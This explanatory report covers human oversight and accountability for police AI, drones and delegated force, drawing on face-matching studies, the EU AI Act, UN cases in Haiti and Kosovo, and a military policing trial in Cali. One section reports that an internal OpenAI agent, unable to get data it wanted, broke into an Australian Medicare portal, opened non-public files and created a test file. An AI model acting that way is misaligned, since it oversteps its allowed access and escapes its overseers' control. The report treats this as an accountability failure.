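Even an attentive reviewer may be unable to spot an error. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of faces to 801 untrained volunteers. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs, nine of which showed different people whom a commercial algorithm had scored as very similar. The volunteers didn't know what the algorithm had concluded, so the experiment measured their eyesight and judgement without automation bias.

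The researchers grouped the pairs by how strict a setting the algorithm needed to reject them. Volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the pairs that passed only a loose setting and 21% of those that passed a much stricter one. Strict software makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones involve people who do look alike. Reviewers' error rates also varied nearly twofold across four algorithms of similar accuracy, so a police force should test its reviewers with the algorithm it plans to buy.

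A strict setting is far better overall than a loose one, even though reviewers miss a larger share of the false matches it produces. In a million comparisons between different people, the loosest setting in the study produces about 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who miss 8.5% of them let 85 through. A setting 100 times stricter produces about 10 false matches, and reviewers who miss 21% of them let about 2 through.

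These were good-quality photographs, and Edakoth and colleagues expect real police images to be worse. They also chose the hardest pairs in each group, which would make the volunteers seem less accurate than they were. The volunteers also rejected about a third of the genuine matches, so human review can leave some suspects unidentified.

### Green and Vagle on required review

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to review its output. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues against relying on this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). He surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although research mostly suggests that people can't. The requirement also lets an agency adopt a system that would otherwise be too flawed to defend, and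 it gives the agency a front-line worker to blame when something goes wrong.

Green uses the example of six trials of live facial recognition by London's police, in which the researchers Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray counted 42 matches that officers could assess. Officers rejected 16 and tried to stop the other 26 people. They lost four in the crowd and checked the identity of 22, and the system had correctly identified only 8 of them. Even if all 16 rejections were correct, officers caught only about half of the known errors.

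Green proposes that agencies prove, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable and that their planned form of human review works, and then submit both claims for public approval. For police work, proving that the review works is the more useful requirement. Reviewers in the face-matching experiment caught most errors, so human review can be worthwhile, but nobody should assume that it is. Public approval is a weaker safeguard, as San Francisco's two votes on lethal robots suggest.

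Vagle, a law professor, thinks the damage goes further in policing. He borrows the term "agnotology", the study of how people deliberately produce ignorance. He argues that AI tools hide how they reach a result and present it as the single best answer. Officers then treat the answer as objective and stop investigating, which he calls "cognitive surrender". The department can later blame the software, which becomes an "accountability sink".

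In the Lipps case, the software's manufacturer said that trained professionals had to corroborate any match independently, but it is still unclear how much corroboration anyone did. The case supports Green's argument as well as Vagle's. But the secrecy of the algorithm, which Vagle emphasises, seems less important here than the failure to investigate. Officers didn't need to understand the software to find out where Lipps had been. Vagle also relies on individual cases, which show that the failure happens but not how often, or whether officers relying on eyewitnesses would have made fewer wrongful arrests.

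### Ways to make reviewers look

Defenders of human review have proposed several improvements, most commonly training, which the West Point results modestly support. However, training can't give reviewers more time or help them distinguish two faces when they can't see the difference.

In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) blame automation bias partly on software designed to be effortless, and propose restoring friction, meaning steps that deliberately slow users down. In the experiment with 2,784 people, participants made fewer corrections when correcting took extra effort, so a police system should make it easy to reject an output and slower to accept one. It could, for example, ask officers to record a judgement before showing them the software's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that measures of this kind reduced over-reliance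 on AI, but that users liked the most effective designs least, so busy officers may look for ways around them.

Supervisors can also plant errors to see whether reviewers notice. Axon offers an option in Draft One, its software for writing police reports, that inserts nonsense an officer has to find and remove. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, is doubtful about such safeguards and says that police forces often don't use them. Obvious nonsense tests only whether the officer at least skimmed the page. A plausible false claim, such as that a suspect "reached for his waistband", would be a better test because that kind of error could send someone to prison.

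Realistic test cases also provide a measured catch rate for the harm formula, which would otherwise rely on a guess. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 66% and 90%. To keep test cases safe, a supervisor must remove them before anyone acts on them and make sure that none ends up in a real case file.

A second reviewer is the most expensive option. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025), a paper on combining human and machine face recognition, cites research in which pairs of people matched unfamiliar faces better than individuals did. If each of two reviewers misses 21% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4.4%. In practice their mistakes won't be independent, because lookalikes that fool one person will often fool another. The benefit shrinks further if the second reviewer can see the first one's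 answer.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the basic rule that developers must design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The category includes several police uses, and it probably covers a drone dispatch agent, since the Act lists systems that dispatch emergency services. The person in charge must be able to:

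- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

It is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a stop button exists than to confirm that a tired operator would press it in time. An operator can also have "awareness" of a bias without overcoming it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A police force that relies on a checklist alone would not answer Green's objection.

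The European Commission's *Article 14* sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. An explanatory recital, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. It can be enough to log their separate checks automatically.

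EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate there, but a police force can't exempt itself. A second check could delay the search for a kidnapped child. But the check is most valuable where a mistake leads to an arrest, and a blanket exemption for the police would remove it in those cases. A national law could instead let one person confirm a match when someone's life is in danger, and require the second check within an hour.

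None of these duties applies to the police yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

### How many drones one person can supervise

Automation lets one person supervise several machines, and a vendor may present this as the main saving. Researchers on human-robot interaction estimate the maximum, which they call fan-out, with a simple formula:

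N = 1 + NT / IT

Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can work safely without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to deal with it. If a drone can fly alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person could in theory manage five drones.

An operator with five such drones would be busy every second. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) tested how well 42 US Navy personnel could redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Performance and situational awareness fell significantly with 16. The results suggested that people do much worse once they are busy more than about 70% of the time. Each drone in the example takes up 20% of the operator's time, so the practical limit is three.

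Even three drones may sometimes be too many for one operator. If each drone needs attention 20% of the time, independently of the others, at least two will need it at once about 10% of the time. During a shooting these demands won't be independent, and all three drones may need a decision in the same few seconds. A force should set the number of drones per operator based on its busiest hour, or have the agent hand drones to a second operator when the first has too many requests to handle.

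One person can supervise many more machines in other kinds of task. Julie Adams and colleagues (2023), in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied military exercises in which one commander directed a swarm of more than 100 air and ground robots. The commander's workload often passed the researchers' threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the missions were completed. That commander gave orders to groups and didn't have to consider what each camera showed. Someone who must judge whether a drone is intruding on a family in their garden has to look at that drone's picture, and better autopilots don't make this faster.

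Most of this research concerns vehicles. Software agents that search records may have a long neglect time and a long interaction time, because the supervisor has to read what the agent did before judging it. A force can measure both times in its own control room and shouldn't rely on a ratio advertised by a vendor.

### When contact is lost

A supervisor cannot stop an agent if the link between them fails, so the agent needs instructions for that case in advance. The safe response depends on the type of agent. A ground robot can usually stop where it is, unless it is blocking a fire exit. A drone can hover briefly in case the link returns, then fly home by a route that avoids crowds. A software agent can finish or undo the change it is making and start nothing new.

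An agent should never treat a supervisor's silence as permission to carry out a coercive task. A US defence department directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, applied this principle to semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If communications failed, the weapon could not choose a target that a human operator hadn't already selected. A police force could apply a similar rule to much milder actions, such as preventing a drone that loses contact from starting to follow someone.

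The link to the drones can also work while nobody is watching, since the supervisor may have fainted, left the desk or turned to another emergency. Train drivers have long had to keep pressing a pedal or answering an alert, and the train brakes if they don't. A control room could likewise ask the supervisor to respond at intervals and recall the drones if no answer comes. The prompt should require a small judgement, such as confirming what one drone is filming, because people can learn to press a button without looking.

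One failure in the control room can cut off contact with every drone at once. The return plan has to give the drones different heights and landing times, because they could collide if they all fly home by the same route. When contact is restored, the supervisor has missed part of the event and needs a short summary before deciding whether the agent may continue.

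## Who answers when a delegated agent causes harm

Even a carefully supervised agent will eventually send officers to the wrong address or crash a drone into someone. Accountability to the person harmed takes four steps: someone records the harm, someone has to explain it, someone independent can judge it, and the person receives a remedy, such as money, an apology or a corrected record.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain its conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. A case in which a police chief resigned but the victim got nothing could meet this definition, so remedying the victim's harm needs a separate step. Recording the software's role also needs its own step, because a person who never learns that software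 picked him out can't ask anyone to explain the software.

### The responsibility gap and the crumple zone

Some philosophers think that even courts that work well may have nobody to judge when a machine causes harm, because no person seems fairly to blame. Andreas Matthias named this problem the *responsibility gap* in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally answer for a machine because they know how it will behave and can control it. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society would have to face the gap.

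Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) argues that armies shouldn't use autonomous weapons, because fighting justly requires that someone can answer for wrongful deaths, and no one can fairly be blamed if such a weapon commits a war crime. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose the wrong target. The commander sent it out but didn't choose the target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it can't suffer.

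A police force can fairly be held responsible for deploying an agent that causes harm, even if nobody could have predicted the specific error, because testing can show roughly how often the agent errs. A force that knows its agent errs once in 1,000 actions, and lets it take 10,000 actions, has accepted about ten errors, even though nobody chose the victims. If nobody could estimate the error rate, the force has to explain why it deployed the agent at all.

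Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, has the opposite worry, that people find someone to blame too easily. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator instead protects the technology and its maker by absorbing the blame.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the software had repeatedly misclassified her and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

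A legislature can respond to both worries by deciding in advance who pays, whoever is at fault. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Public bodies may run some vehicles without insurance, in which case the owner pays. Under a second Act, passed in 2024, the person in the driver's seat will generally be immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, which protects against Elish's problem.

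These rules settle who pays, but victims may want more than payment. *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) argues that people who suffer harm often want to see a wrongdoer punished, and that a robot may leave them with no suitable one. They might then lose faith in the law or pick a scapegoat. A payment scheme can't fully answer this objection, but it lets a court compensate victims without wrongly blaming the nearest operator.

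### Cholera in Haiti and the UN's immunity

Peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in October 2010. Sewage from a base housing Nepalese troops got into a tributary of the Artibonite, the country's largest river. The epidemic killed nearly 10,000 people and made more than 800,000 ill.

The record of the outbreak was good, mostly thanks to outsiders. The French epidemiologist Renaud Piarroux traced the first cases to the river near the base within weeks. An explanation took much longer. In 2011 a panel of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General agreed that human waste had contaminated the river, but attributed the outbreak to a combination of circumstances, including poor sanitation and the population's lack of immunity. The panel concluded that no group or individual was at fault, which effectively left a responsibility gap even though no machine was involved.

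About 5,000 victims submitted claims to the UN that year, asking for compensation, an apology and better water and sanitation. The UN's agreement with Haiti provided for a commission to hear such claims, but nobody set one up. In 2013 the UN rejected the claims, saying they would require a review of political and policy matters.

The victims then sued in New York, in *Georges v. United Nations*. The UN has *immunity*, a legal bar that keeps a body or its personnel from being sued or prosecuted. The treaty that grants this immunity also requires the UN to provide a way of settling private claims, and the victims argued that the UN had lost its immunity by failing to provide one. In August 2016 a federal appeals court disagreed, because under the treaty the UN loses its immunity only if it expressly waives it, which it had not done.

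Immunity from national courts is defensible because, without it, a hostile government could use its courts to hamper a mission, and states might stop contributing troops. But these reasons don't justify having no court or commission at all.

In December 2016 the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, apologised for the UN's response to the cholera outbreak in Haiti. The UN planned to raise $400 million over two years for cholera treatment, sanitation and help for victims. By 2020 its trust fund had raised only about 5% of that, or roughly $25 for each person who fell ill. The remedy is hard to call a right because it depended on voluntary donations. The UN spent money on community projects and made no individual payments to bereaved families.

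### Kosovo's panel and the Dutch courts

The UN governed Kosovo after the 1999 war, with its own police and courts, and its mission there was immune from lawsuits. In 2006 the mission created a Human Rights Advisory Panel of three independent members, who could examine complaints against the mission. The panel received more than 500 complaints. Many came from relatives of people who had disappeared or died in 1999 and 2000, and these relatives said that UN police had failed to investigate.

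The panel made the mission explain its conduct and could judge that conduct against human rights law. But it could only recommend a remedy, and the head of the mission had complete discretion over whether to act. In 2016 the panel found that the mission had violated the rights of Roma families by leaving them for years in camps contaminated with lead, and it recommended compensation. The UN expressed regret and announced a voluntary trust fund for community projects, as it had in Haiti.

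The mission also controlled the panel's rules. In 2009 the panel was examining the deaths of two protesters whom Romanian officers serving with the UN police had shot with rubber bullets. The mission changed the admissibility rules, and the panel had to set the case aside for two years. The police could do the same to an oversight board for police AI if they wrote its rules.

Relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica in July 1995 had more success suing the Netherlands than suing the UN. Dutch UN peacekeepers were protecting the town when Bosnian Serb forces took it and killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys. Dutch and European judges upheld the UN's immunity, but the Dutch courts held that the Netherlands could be liable for what its soldiers did while its government had effective control over them. Serving in a UN force therefore didn't transfer all responsibility for the soldiers' actions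 to the UN.

The liability was narrow. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the state partly liable for the deaths of about 350 men who had taken refuge inside the peacekeepers' compound, because the soldiers should have given them the choice of staying when everyone else left. The judges put the men's chance of survival, had they stayed, at 10%, and made the state liable for 10% of the relatives' losses. A lower court had put the chance at 30%. In 2021 the government opened a scheme that paid widows €15,000 and other close relatives €10,000.

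This method could be useful for AI, where a victim may struggle to prove that better supervision would have prevented the harm. If a police force skipped a required review that catches 60% of false face matches, a court could make it pay 60% of the losses from a wrongful arrest. The Dutch judges had to guess their percentage, but a force that tests its reviewers with planted errors would have measured how many they catch.

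### What changed for the new force in Haiti

The 2025 mandate for Haiti's Gang Suppression Force reflects some of this history. In paragraph 18, the UN Security Council asks the participating states to set up a compliance mechanism to prevent, investigate and publicly report human rights abuses. The states should also offer safe ways to complain, investigate allegations promptly, and send home units when there is credible evidence of misconduct. In paragraph 19, the Council calls on them to manage their waste and wastewater so that they don't spread disease.

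The two paragraphs considerably strengthen the record and the explanation. They do less for judgement, because the states that supply the troops also run the mechanism. Neither paragraph provides for compensation. Under the wastewater clause, Haiti's own authorities "bear shared responsibility" for guarding against water-borne disease. This is sensible for public health, but a future defendant could use it to argue for paying less.

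In July 2026 the force signed an agreement with the Haitian government that confirmed the force's legal personality, according to Xinhua. A body with legal personality can sign contracts, own property and, in principle, be sued by victims. But the agreement also gives the force and its personnel protections for the "independent exercise of their functions", and in September the Security Council encouraged other states to grant them privileges and immunities. Victims may therefore know whom to sue but be unable to take the case to court. They also need a claims commission that is set up before anyone is hurt, which Haiti lacked in 2010.

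Documenting handovers is a smaller step that may help with detention, since a record at least shows who was holding a person on a given day. Al Momento's *Gobierno haitiano firmó un acuerdo con Fuerza Antibandas* reports a memorandum from the same month that sets out how the force hands detainees and seized weapons to the Haitian authorities.

These accountability rules cover only the Gang Suppression Force. According to UA.News' *Haiti ratifies cooperation agreement with El Salvador*, El Salvador sent about 2,500 soldiers to Haiti after an attack on four of its aircraft mechanics on 18 October, and its vice president has said that the agreement between the two countries will stay secret. According to Canal 12's *Haití promete restablecer el orden con apoyo de El Salvador*, the UN said that the great majority of the Salvadorans are outside the force, so the UN support office that checks compliance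 with the UN's human rights policy doesn't cover them. A government can therefore avoid one delegate's accountability rules by using another delegate.

### Armed drones and Vectus Global

Human Rights Watch's *Haiti* (2026) counts at least 1,243 deaths from the Haitian government's drone strikes in 141 operations between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026. The dead included 17 children and at least 43 adults who reportedly belonged to no criminal group. On 20 September 2025, a drone exploded near a sports complex where a gang was giving presents to children, killing nine children aged 3 to 12.

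The UN's political office in Haiti, BINUH, attributes the drone strikes there to a task force set up by Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé and supported by Vectus Global, a private military company. Erik Prince, the founder of Blackwater, leads Vectus, which has a US licence to export its services to Haiti. The Straits Times' *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes, including 60 civilians* reports that controllers follow suspects on live video. People apparently choose the targets, so Matthias's responsibility gap doesn't arise.

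The four steps mostly fail anyway. The UN and human rights groups have recorded many of the deaths, but The Republic reports that the task force has operated outside the oversight of the national police. By March 2026 the government had told other countries nothing about the task force's mandate or composition, according to JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says*. A UN report that month found no sign of any investigation into whether the operations were legal, or of any accountability mechanism for victims, according to Internazionale's *Gangs tighten grip on Haiti despite more aggressive policing, UN report finds* (2026).

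Some evidence supports defenders of the strikes. BINUH's *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026) partly credits security operations with stopping gangs from expanding in the capital in late 2025. Its figures also imply that drone and helicopter operations killed or injured 590 people that quarter, of whom 32 (about 5%) were residents with no gang ties, compared with 147 of 789 (about 19%) in ground operations. By this measure, the air operations appear more selective.

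However, without investigations nobody has tested whether the other 558 were gang members. The count also leaves out the main legal problem, which is that even a perfectly accurate strike can be unlawful. The UN human rights office said that some or even most of these strikes could be called targeted killings, because operators deliberately used lethal force against people they had identified in advance, according to UNOG Newsroom's *Haiti UN Human Rights report on impact of the expanding reach*. The report quoted by Pelaez-Fernandez and Morland states that police operations against an individual should aim at arrest.

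UA.News reports that the UN counted at least 87 civilians, including 21 children, killed by drones in Haiti between July 2025 and September 2026. In May 2026 Haiti opened two special judicial units, one of which deals with mass crimes and could in principle hear such cases. But a July report by the United Nations (2026) records no progress in prosecuting several massacres dating back as far as 2017. In November the UN's human rights chief was still asking the Haitian authorities to investigate alleged violations, according to the UN News story reproduced in Carroll's *Haiti and Civilian Protection...or Lack thereof...November 2026*.

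The United States has some influence over Vectus that victims lack, because the company needs a US licence. A government that licenses a contractor or an AI supplier to work for a foreign security force could make incident reports and a compensation fund conditions of the licence.

### Robert Williams and the Detroit police

On 9 January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. They suspected him of stealing watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in 2018. Face recognition software had compared a blurry security camera image with driving licence photographs and returned an old picture of Williams as a possible match. Police put the picture in a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she identified him as the thief.

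The state police sent the match with a written warning that it was not sufficient grounds for an arrest. That summer, Detroit's police chief said publicly that the software, used on its own, would misidentify people 95 to 97% of the time. The department must have known that some of its matches would be wrong. The failure was in the investigation, as it was in Angela Lipps's case in Tennessee.

Unlike many people in his position, Williams learned during questioning that a computer had picked him out. He sued the city, the police chief and the detective in 2021, with help from the ACLU. American law makes such cases difficult. Individual officers have "qualified immunity" unless they violated clearly established rights. Under a 1978 Supreme Court ruling, a city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, whereas a private company is normally liable for its employees' actions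 at work.

Detroit settled for $300,000 in June 2024, nearly four and a half years after the arrest. Its police may no longer arrest anyone based only on a face recognition result, or on a line-up that follows directly from one without other evidence. The city also had to review cases since 2017 in which it used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant, which may help people who never learned why they were arrested. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

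This is the best result of any case here, but because the parties settled, no court ruled on who was liable. The companies that supplied the software weren't defendants and paid nothing, although the warning on the match gives them a reasonable defence.

### An AI agent in an Australian government portal

The other AI case doesn't involve police, but it shows how long the first step can take when an agent acts on its own. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. When the agent couldn't get the data it was looking for, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

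| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in and opens non-public files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Government staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
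| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

The direct harm was small. The agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence it had seen patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent also created a small test file on the server, which suggests it could have done more.

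OpenAI had the only useful record. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, but should have told the government much sooner. OpenAI had publicly apologised the week before and explained itself at the hearing, but the government is still considering whether the agent's actions broke any law.

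Most of the delay came before OpenAI documented the incident. The relevant logs had existed for weeks before OpenAI reviewed billions of past runs and found the breach. The government was also slow in places. OpenAI emailed its warning to a general inbox, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours, and the Prime Minister's office heard nine days after it arrived.

### What each remedy costs and who escapes it

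Liability is supposed to make careless deployment expensive as well as compensate victims. How well it does this depends on how many victims claim and win:

expected payment = E × c × w × H

E is the number of harmful errors, c is the share of victims who make a claim, w is the share of claims that succeed, and H is the average harm. Suppose an agent does $50,000 of harm to each of ten people a year. If a fifth of them claim and half of those win, the police pay an average of $50,000 a year for $500,000 of harm.

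Removing the need to prove fault could raise w, the share of claims that succeed, to nearly 100%, doubling the payment to $100,000. Telling every victim that software was involved might raise c, the share of victims who claim, from 20% to 80%, quadrupling the payment to $200,000. Both reforms together would raise it to $400,000. These figures are invented, but making claims easier to win does little for victims who don't know they can bring one.

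| Remedy | Main cost | Who can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability of the agency | Public money, and useful projects that a cautious force abandons | Officials who chose the system; the supplier, unless the agency can recover the money |
| Supplier liability | Higher prices and fewer willing suppliers | A force that uses sound software carelessly |
| Compulsory insurance | Premiums and the insurer's conditions | A careless force, if its premium doesn't rise |
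| Right to sue | Years of effort and legal fees | Anyone with immunity, or whose role stays hidden |
| Ombudsman | Staff and expert advice | A body that ignores the recommendations |
| Logs and incident reports | Storage, staff time and some privacy | Anyone who doesn't look for incidents |

*Strict liability* means that the agency pays for harm without anyone having to prove carelessness. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) gives a further economic argument for it. An agency that takes reasonable care pays nothing under a negligence rule, however many flights it makes, but under strict liability each extra flight adds to what it can expect to pay, so it has a reason to skip the pointless ones. That makes strict liability a good fit for AI agents, which agencies are likely to use often.

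The weakness of holding a police force liable is that it pays with public money. In *Police Indemnification* (2014), Joanna Schwartz found that American officers personally paid 0.02% of the money that plaintiffs received in civil rights cases in her sample. Taxpayers or insurers paid nearly all the rest. If payments come from a city's general budget, the police may hardly notice them, so a council that wants to deter harm should take at least part of the cost from the police budget.

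Supplier liability puts the cost on the company that can fix the model. A new EU directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects in products sold after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It probably does not cover the most common serious harm from police software, a wrongful arrest that causes no medically recognised injury. Suppliers can also try to shift their losses to the buyer through an indemnity clause.

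Insurance makes sure there is money to pay for the harm, and an insurer may require better training before it covers a small force. But insurance works best when losses are independent, and copies of one model can fail together. If 100 cities each have a 1% chance a year of a $10 million loss, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If all the cities run the same model, the insurer may instead face a 1% chance of owing $1 billion in a given year. It may respond by excluding AI from the policy.

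An ombudsman can investigate at no cost to the victim and can look at patterns that no single lawsuit would reveal. Advisory powers can be effective, since English councils carry out more than 99% of their ombudsman's recommendations, which aren't binding. A council that refuses has to explain itself to local voters and newspapers. Advisory powers seemed worthless in Kosovo, but the mission there faced no election. For police AI, an ombudsman should have guaranteed access to the logs and a right to a public answer within a fixed time.

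Reporting duties can fail because of how they define their terms. The EU AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. But the 15 days start only when the supplier becomes aware, so the rule wouldn't have shortened the first 54 days, before OpenAI knew. The breach also probably wasn't "serious" in the Act's sense, which requires things like death, major damage or a violation of fundamental rights. A better rule for police agents would require a report of any action outside the agent's mandate, harmful or not, and a search of the logs at fixed intervals. It would also produce many trivial reports.

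The specimen mandate for the drone dispatch agent has no liability clause, but a city could add one. Under that clause, the city would compensate people for injury or damage caused by a drone under the agent's control, without requiring proof of fault, and would decide each claim within 90 days. If officers stopped someone because of the agent's output, the city would tell that person that software had played a part, after a short delay if an investigation required it. An ombudsman would hear disputes, and the city could recover what it had paid from the supplier if the model was defective. The duty commander would be responsible for ignoring a warning, but not for failing to notice something that the screen didn't show. The clause would need to set a fixed payment for intrusive filming, because a family whose garden appeared on a police screen would find it almost impossible to prove a financial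 loss.

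## What happened when soldiers were given police work

A delegation can have a clear mandate, close supervision and a fair compensation scheme and still not reduce crime. The best evidence on whether soldiers reduce crime when they do police work comes from Cali, Colombia's third-largest city. The army patrolled two dangerous districts there in 2019, and researchers randomly chose which blocks it would visit. Blair and Weintraub (2023), in *Little evidence that military policing reduces crime or improves human security*, say this is the first such experiment they know of.

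### The trial in Cali

Cali recorded 46.7 homicides per 100,000 residents in 2018, more than three times the rate in Bogotá. Under Plan Fortaleza, the city sent soldiers to two of its 22 districts, home to about 215,000 people. Officials had already chosen the districts, so researchers randomised only which blocks within them the soldiers would patrol. They picked about one block in six in each of 30 neighbourhoods.

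| Group | Blocks | Army patrols |
|---|---|---|
| Patrolled | 214 | Scheduled about every six days |
| Adjacent | 765 | None scheduled, but next to a patrolled block |
| Control | 275 | None scheduled, and not next to a patrolled block |

(The paper's total is 1,255 blocks, one more than the sum of these groups.) The adjacent group served to show whether crime moved to nearby blocks or fell there too.

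The trial ran from 30 September to 18 November 2019. On weekdays between 5 p.m. and midnight, seven or eight teams of six to eight heavily armed soldiers checked identity papers, searched people for drugs and weapons, set up roadblocks and detained suspects. Visits to each block were planned to last 30 minutes but averaged 11, partly because the blocks were small. Over the seven weeks, soldiers spent roughly an hour and a half per block. The police kept working in all three groups.

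Civilian monitors rode with the soldiers, guided them to the right blocks by GPS and noted how they behaved. Each night, the soldiers reached 85 to 100% of their scheduled blocks. The researchers also had official records of crimes and complaints about abuse. They surveyed 2,096 residents and business owners during the patrols and in the following month, and another 7,921 people two to three months after the patrols ended.

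### Crime during and after the patrols

The table compares the patrolled and adjacent blocks with the control blocks. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals. The survey results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary.

| Outcome | Patrolled blocks | Adjacent blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded crimes per block, during patrols | +0.003 (−0.068 to 0.074) | −0.038 (−0.097 to 0.022) |
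| Recorded crimes per block, in the six weeks after | +0.110 (0.011 to 0.208) | +0.083 (−0.003 to 0.169) |
| Being a victim of crime, during patrols (survey) | +0.006 (−0.077 to 0.089) | +0.026 (−0.034 to 0.086) |
| Being a victim of crime, after patrols (survey) | −0.007 (−0.098 to 0.085) | +0.013 (−0.061 to 0.087) |
| Witnessing crime, after patrols (survey) | +0.153 (0.051 to 0.256) | +0.186 (0.101 to 0.270) |

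Recorded crime was almost the same on patrolled and control blocks while the patrols lasted, even at night, when the soldiers were out. But crime on any single block is rare, with an average of 0.16 recorded crimes per control block, so the uncertainty interval for the effect runs from about 43% fewer crimes to 46% more. Blair and Weintraub argue that the trial could have detected even small changes, and a separate calculation favours "no effect" by about nine to one, but the interval also includes a moderate reduction in crime.

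After the soldiers left, patrolled blocks had 0.110 more crimes each than control blocks (69% more), or about 24 extra crimes in total. Residents also reported witnessing more crime, but not being victims more often. The police don't seem to have abandoned these blocks, because residents there reported seeing more officers after the patrols than residents of control blocks did. Blair and Weintraub doubt that the increase occurred because the patrols made people more watchful and readier to report crimes, since the crimes residents said they saw, such as drug dealing, were mostly not the kinds that increased in the official records. They have no firm explanation for the increase.

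The increase may also be due to chance. By the usual statistical test, a difference this large would arise only 2.9% of the time if the patrols had no effect. That test can mislead here because the lottery result for one block also determined which group its neighbours joined. The researchers therefore added a stricter check, randomisation inference, which reruns the lottery many times on a computer and counts how often chance alone produces such a difference. Chance did so in 13.6% of the reruns. The evidence for the increase in witnessing crime was stronger, at 3.8% on the same check.

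This probably explains why the published title is so cautious. The working paper, Blair and Weintraub's *Military Policing Exacerbates Crime and Human Rights Abuses*, had the same estimates, but its main table used only the usual test, under which the later rise in crime was significant. A September 2021 version softened the claim about abuses and was titled *Military Policing Exacerbates Crime and May Increase Human Rights Abuses*. Once the main table included the stricter check, "exacerbates" would have been hard to defend.

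*The Impact of Military Policing Program in Colombia*, a summary by Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that helped run the trial, still repeats the earlier claim that the later increase in crime was large and statistically significant. An official who read only this summary would think the evidence of harm was stronger than it is.

### Abuse by the police, not the soldiers

In the first survey, only 10 of 2,085 people reported verbal or physical abuse by soldiers, the main fear of critics of military policing. Seventy-two reported abuse by police officers. People on patrolled blocks were 3.7 percentage points more likely than those on control blocks to report police abuse. Under the stricter check, a difference this large had a 10.3% probability of arising by chance. In the later survey, people on adjacent blocks were 3 percentage points more likely to report police abuse,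 and that result passed the check.

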